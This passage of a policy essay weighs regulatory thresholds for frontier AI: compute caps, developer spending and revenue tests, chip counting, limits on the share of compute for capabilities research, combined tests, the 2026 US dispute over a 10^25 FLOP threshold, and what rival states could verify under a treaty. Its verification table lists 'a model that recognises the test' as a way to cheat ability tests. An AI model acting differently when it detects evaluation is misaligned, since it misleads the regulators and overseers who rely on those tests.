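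How much AI speeds up AI research is even harder to measure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures: the share of research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. These measures are sensible, and Anthropic has published a snapshot of them, but METR's assessment of the company showed that such evidence is hard to interpret even with unusual access. A national regulator could at least demand the confidential part of this evidence, which a rival government would be unlikely to receive.

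### Rules that apply to the company

A law can target developers instead of individual models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). They would regulate the few large companies at the frontier, which a law could identify by their yearly spending on AI research and development. Some of the risk comes from how a company behaves rather than from any one model. For example, a company may use a powerful system internally for months before release, or guard its research secrets poorly.

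The case for measuring a developer's spending looks stronger after Anthropic's disclosure about compute. A company that trains several frontier models just below 10^26 FLOP escapes a rule about single training runs, but its budget still shows that it is a frontier developer. The developer also knows its spending in advance, and a tax authority or securities regulator can check it with existing methods.

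Revenue is a worse test than spending because a new laboratory might raise billions of dollars and train a frontier model before selling anything. California's heavier duties, which depend on revenue, would not apply to it. A spending test would cover it, unless the laboratory spread the costs over several affiliates or let a cloud company pay for the chips as an investment.

Neither test covers a small group that distils an open-weight model or trains a biological design tool for a few thousand dollars. Ball and Ramakrishnan could answer that such groups are numerous and that no law aimed at frontier developers will reach them. That is fair for domestic regulation, where other laws can deal with misuse, but in a treaty it is a large gap. A worse gap in a treaty is that a military laboratory has no revenue and a government can hide what it spends.

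### Counting chips, and dividing them up

Rules can also limit compute before anyone assigns it to a training run. A rule about chips covers training, inference, experiments and the generation of training data, because all of them need hardware. It also limits secret training, because if a country has at most n chips outside monitored facilities, each sustaining s FLOP per second, nobody there can secretly use more than n × s × t FLOP in t seconds. The MIRI draft uses its limit of 16 H100s this way.

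Inspectors can count chips without learning anything about a model, but a state can smuggle chips or, at great expense, build them in secret. A chip count also shows only what someone could do with the chips, since a data centre that serves a billion users may hold the same hardware as one that trains a forbidden model.

Dean and Larsen would look at how a company uses its chips. In their example, an AI company devotes 64 per cent of its compute to capabilities research, which makes its models more able, and 19 per cent to serving customers. Their plan would shift most of the research compute to other uses, and they estimate a year's delay, assuming a 15 per cent limit on capabilities work.

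To check the limit, the company logs every job on its chips, including the chip-hours, the user, the code or model, and the data. People and AI classifiers then sort the jobs. Any job that improves AI abilities counts towards the limit, even if it also improves safety. So do experiments, the generation of training data, and answers to customers that the company later trains on. The company might publish the totals every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not counted towards the limit, and an outside auditor would verify both.

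This would catch much that a cap on single runs misses. When a company generates reasoning examples with a strong model and trains a small one on them, the log includes both steps. It also includes the many small experiments behind a new method. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that the classification is the weak point. They consider their basic version too easy to cheat, and worry most about companies using outside chips or labelling capabilities work as something else. They think auditors could keep the error to about 6 per cent with extra measures. If that means six percentage points, a company that reported 15 per cent might be using 21 per cent, two-fifths more than the limit allows.

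A limit on the share of compute a company can spend on capabilities research also loosens as its total compute grows. Suppose a company's computing capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, Epoch AI's estimate for the world as a whole. After about 18 months, 15 per cent of its chips can do as much capabilities research as 64 per cent could at the start. The limit does not rule out any particular model either. A company with 100,000 H100s could put 15 per cent of a year's compute into one run of about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP, 190 times the MIRI cap. Dean and Larsen offer their plan as a way to gain time for something more durable, and given these numbers it could hardly do more than that.

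### Putting measures together

Several advisers recommend combining measures because each has different weaknesses. In their California report, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues sort thresholds into those based on the developer, cost, the model's abilities and its impact, such as the number of users. They find compute the most attractive measure of cost but advise against relying on it alone for most purposes. They have reservations about general tests of company size, although the legislature later paired compute with revenue in SB 53.

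How a law combines two tests matters as much as which tests it chooses. The earlier invented example of 200 planned models can be extended with a second test, independent of compute, that flags 80 per cent of the dangerous models and 20 per cent of the harmless ones.

| Rule | Dangerous models caught, out of 10 | Harmless models caught, out of 190 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold alone | 9 | 30 |
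| Model must meet both tests | about 7 | 6 |
| Model must meet either test | nearly 10 | 62 |

SB 53 applies its heavier duties only to developers that meet both its compute and revenue tests, which spares small companies but lets a larger number of dangerous models through. That is a reasonable tradeoff for a reporting law. A ban on superintelligence has to cover any model that meets either of its tests, because missing even one dangerous model would be unacceptable. Such a ban would forbid about twice as many harmless models as one based on compute alone.

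Hooker, and Cohere in the policy primer based on her work, suggest two further changes. One is that a threshold could move with the field, for instance by covering the models released each year that used the most compute. This would keep a reporting rule focused on outliers without new legislation. It would not suit a cap, which has to fall over time, because the threshold would rise as developers trained larger models.

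Another proposal is a composite index, which would combine compute with measures of ability and risk. Averaging these measures can hide a high score on a dangerous ability. Suppose an index gives equal weight to compute, general ability and biological skill, each scored from 0 to 1, and the rule applies above 0.6. A small model with scores of 0.2, 0.2 and 1.0 averages 0.47 and goes unregulated, though it may be the best biological tool in existence. Separate limits on each score would avoid this, but would make the rule longer.

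### The American dispute over 10^25 FLOP

The choice between these designs became a political question in the autumn of 2026. On 16 October *Politico* published a draft federal safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The next day David Sacks attacked its compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes a post in which he granted that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but said the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He repeated the objection on 30 November. According to EconoTimes, he was by then arguing that large laboratories could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than smaller rivals.

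Anthropic supports a lower threshold because, it says, a 10^26 threshold excludes capable models, including most of its own from 2026. IT之家 reports Sam McCandlish as saying that the company called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers' models. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most competitors because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. He also wants the rules to consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research.

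Sacks is right that start-ups could eventually reach the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If the price of compute keeps falling at the rate Heim and Koessler cite, the chips for a run of that size will cost about $1 million by 2030, which many start-ups could afford. He is less convincing about the present. He puts the leading models at around 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold, but some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took less than 10^26, which is less than ten times the threshold.

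No single FLOP threshold satisfies both sides, because one high enough to exclude the start-ups of 2030 already misses today's frontier models. Adding a test of company size comes closer, and McCandlish's version includes one in principle, since it applies to large developers. With a revenue test like California's, a small company could pass 10^25 FLOP without taking on the heavier duties. People would then argue about how the law defines "large" and whether that definition keeps pace with the industry. The test would also fail to cover a small company that trained a dangerous model, which Sacks presumably considers an acceptable trade-off.

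Much of the criticism of Anthropic's draft bill did not concern FLOP. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, and argues that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino explains that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a model, with an independent evaluator's assessment to support the request. Mowshowitz wants the government to block the model first and let the company contest the decision afterwards.

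Under either procedure somebody examines the model itself, so Congress can set the compute threshold somewhat too low without doing much harm. If treaty negotiators adopted the same 10^25 FLOP as a cap, setting it too low would do more harm, because the cap would rule out larger models without anyone examining them.

### What two hostile governments could check

Almost any of these measures could work within one country, because a government can demand a company's accounts and logs, put auditors in its offices, and punish false statements. It can't do this to a rival state, which may be unwilling to show its best model to anyone. The table compares the measures on that basis.

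| Measure | Available before training? | What a rival state would need to see | Likely way to cheat | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and cluster size | Yes | Buildings, power use and chip sales | Hidden or smuggled chips | Treaty |
| Training compute | Yes | Chips and records of what they ran | Undeclared runs; work done by a teacher model | Treaty |
| Pretraining loss | As a forecast | The model, its training code and a secret test text | Spoiling predictions that don't matter | Domestic law; a treaty with joint inspection |
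| Ability tests | No | The finished model | Weak testing; a model that recognises the test | Domestic law; setting a treaty's limits |
| Share of compute for research | Yes, as a plan | Complete logs, code and data | Calling research something else | Domestic law or company pledges |
| Revenue or spending | Yes | Company and state accounts | Affiliates and secret budgets | Domestic law |

Only the measures in the first two rows fit a treaty in which neither side trusts the other with its models. They also track ability least directly, because an inspector has to learn more about a model to measure more directly what it can do. Cryptographic methods might one day let a state prove a model's loss or test score without revealing anything else, but a treaty signed soon could not depend on them.

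If both governments moved their advanced chips into data centres that the other could audit, as Plan A proposes, inspectors could run agreed tests on site and neither side would have to hand over a copy of its model. The MIRI draft would already give inspectors this kind of access for runs between its two thresholds. With this access, inspectors could use loss and ability tests to stop a permitted run that turned out stronger than expected. The hardware limits would still have to come first, because inspectors can only test models in data centres they know about.

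Ability tests can also help two governments decide how fast to lower a compute cap, without either having to trust the other. Each can download the leading open-weight models, measure their loss and test their abilities itself, then compare the results with the models' estimated training compute. This would give both sides independent evidence of how fast the compute needed for a given ability is falling. The evidence would come a few months late, since open-weight models trail the frontier, and it would miss methods that either side kept secret.
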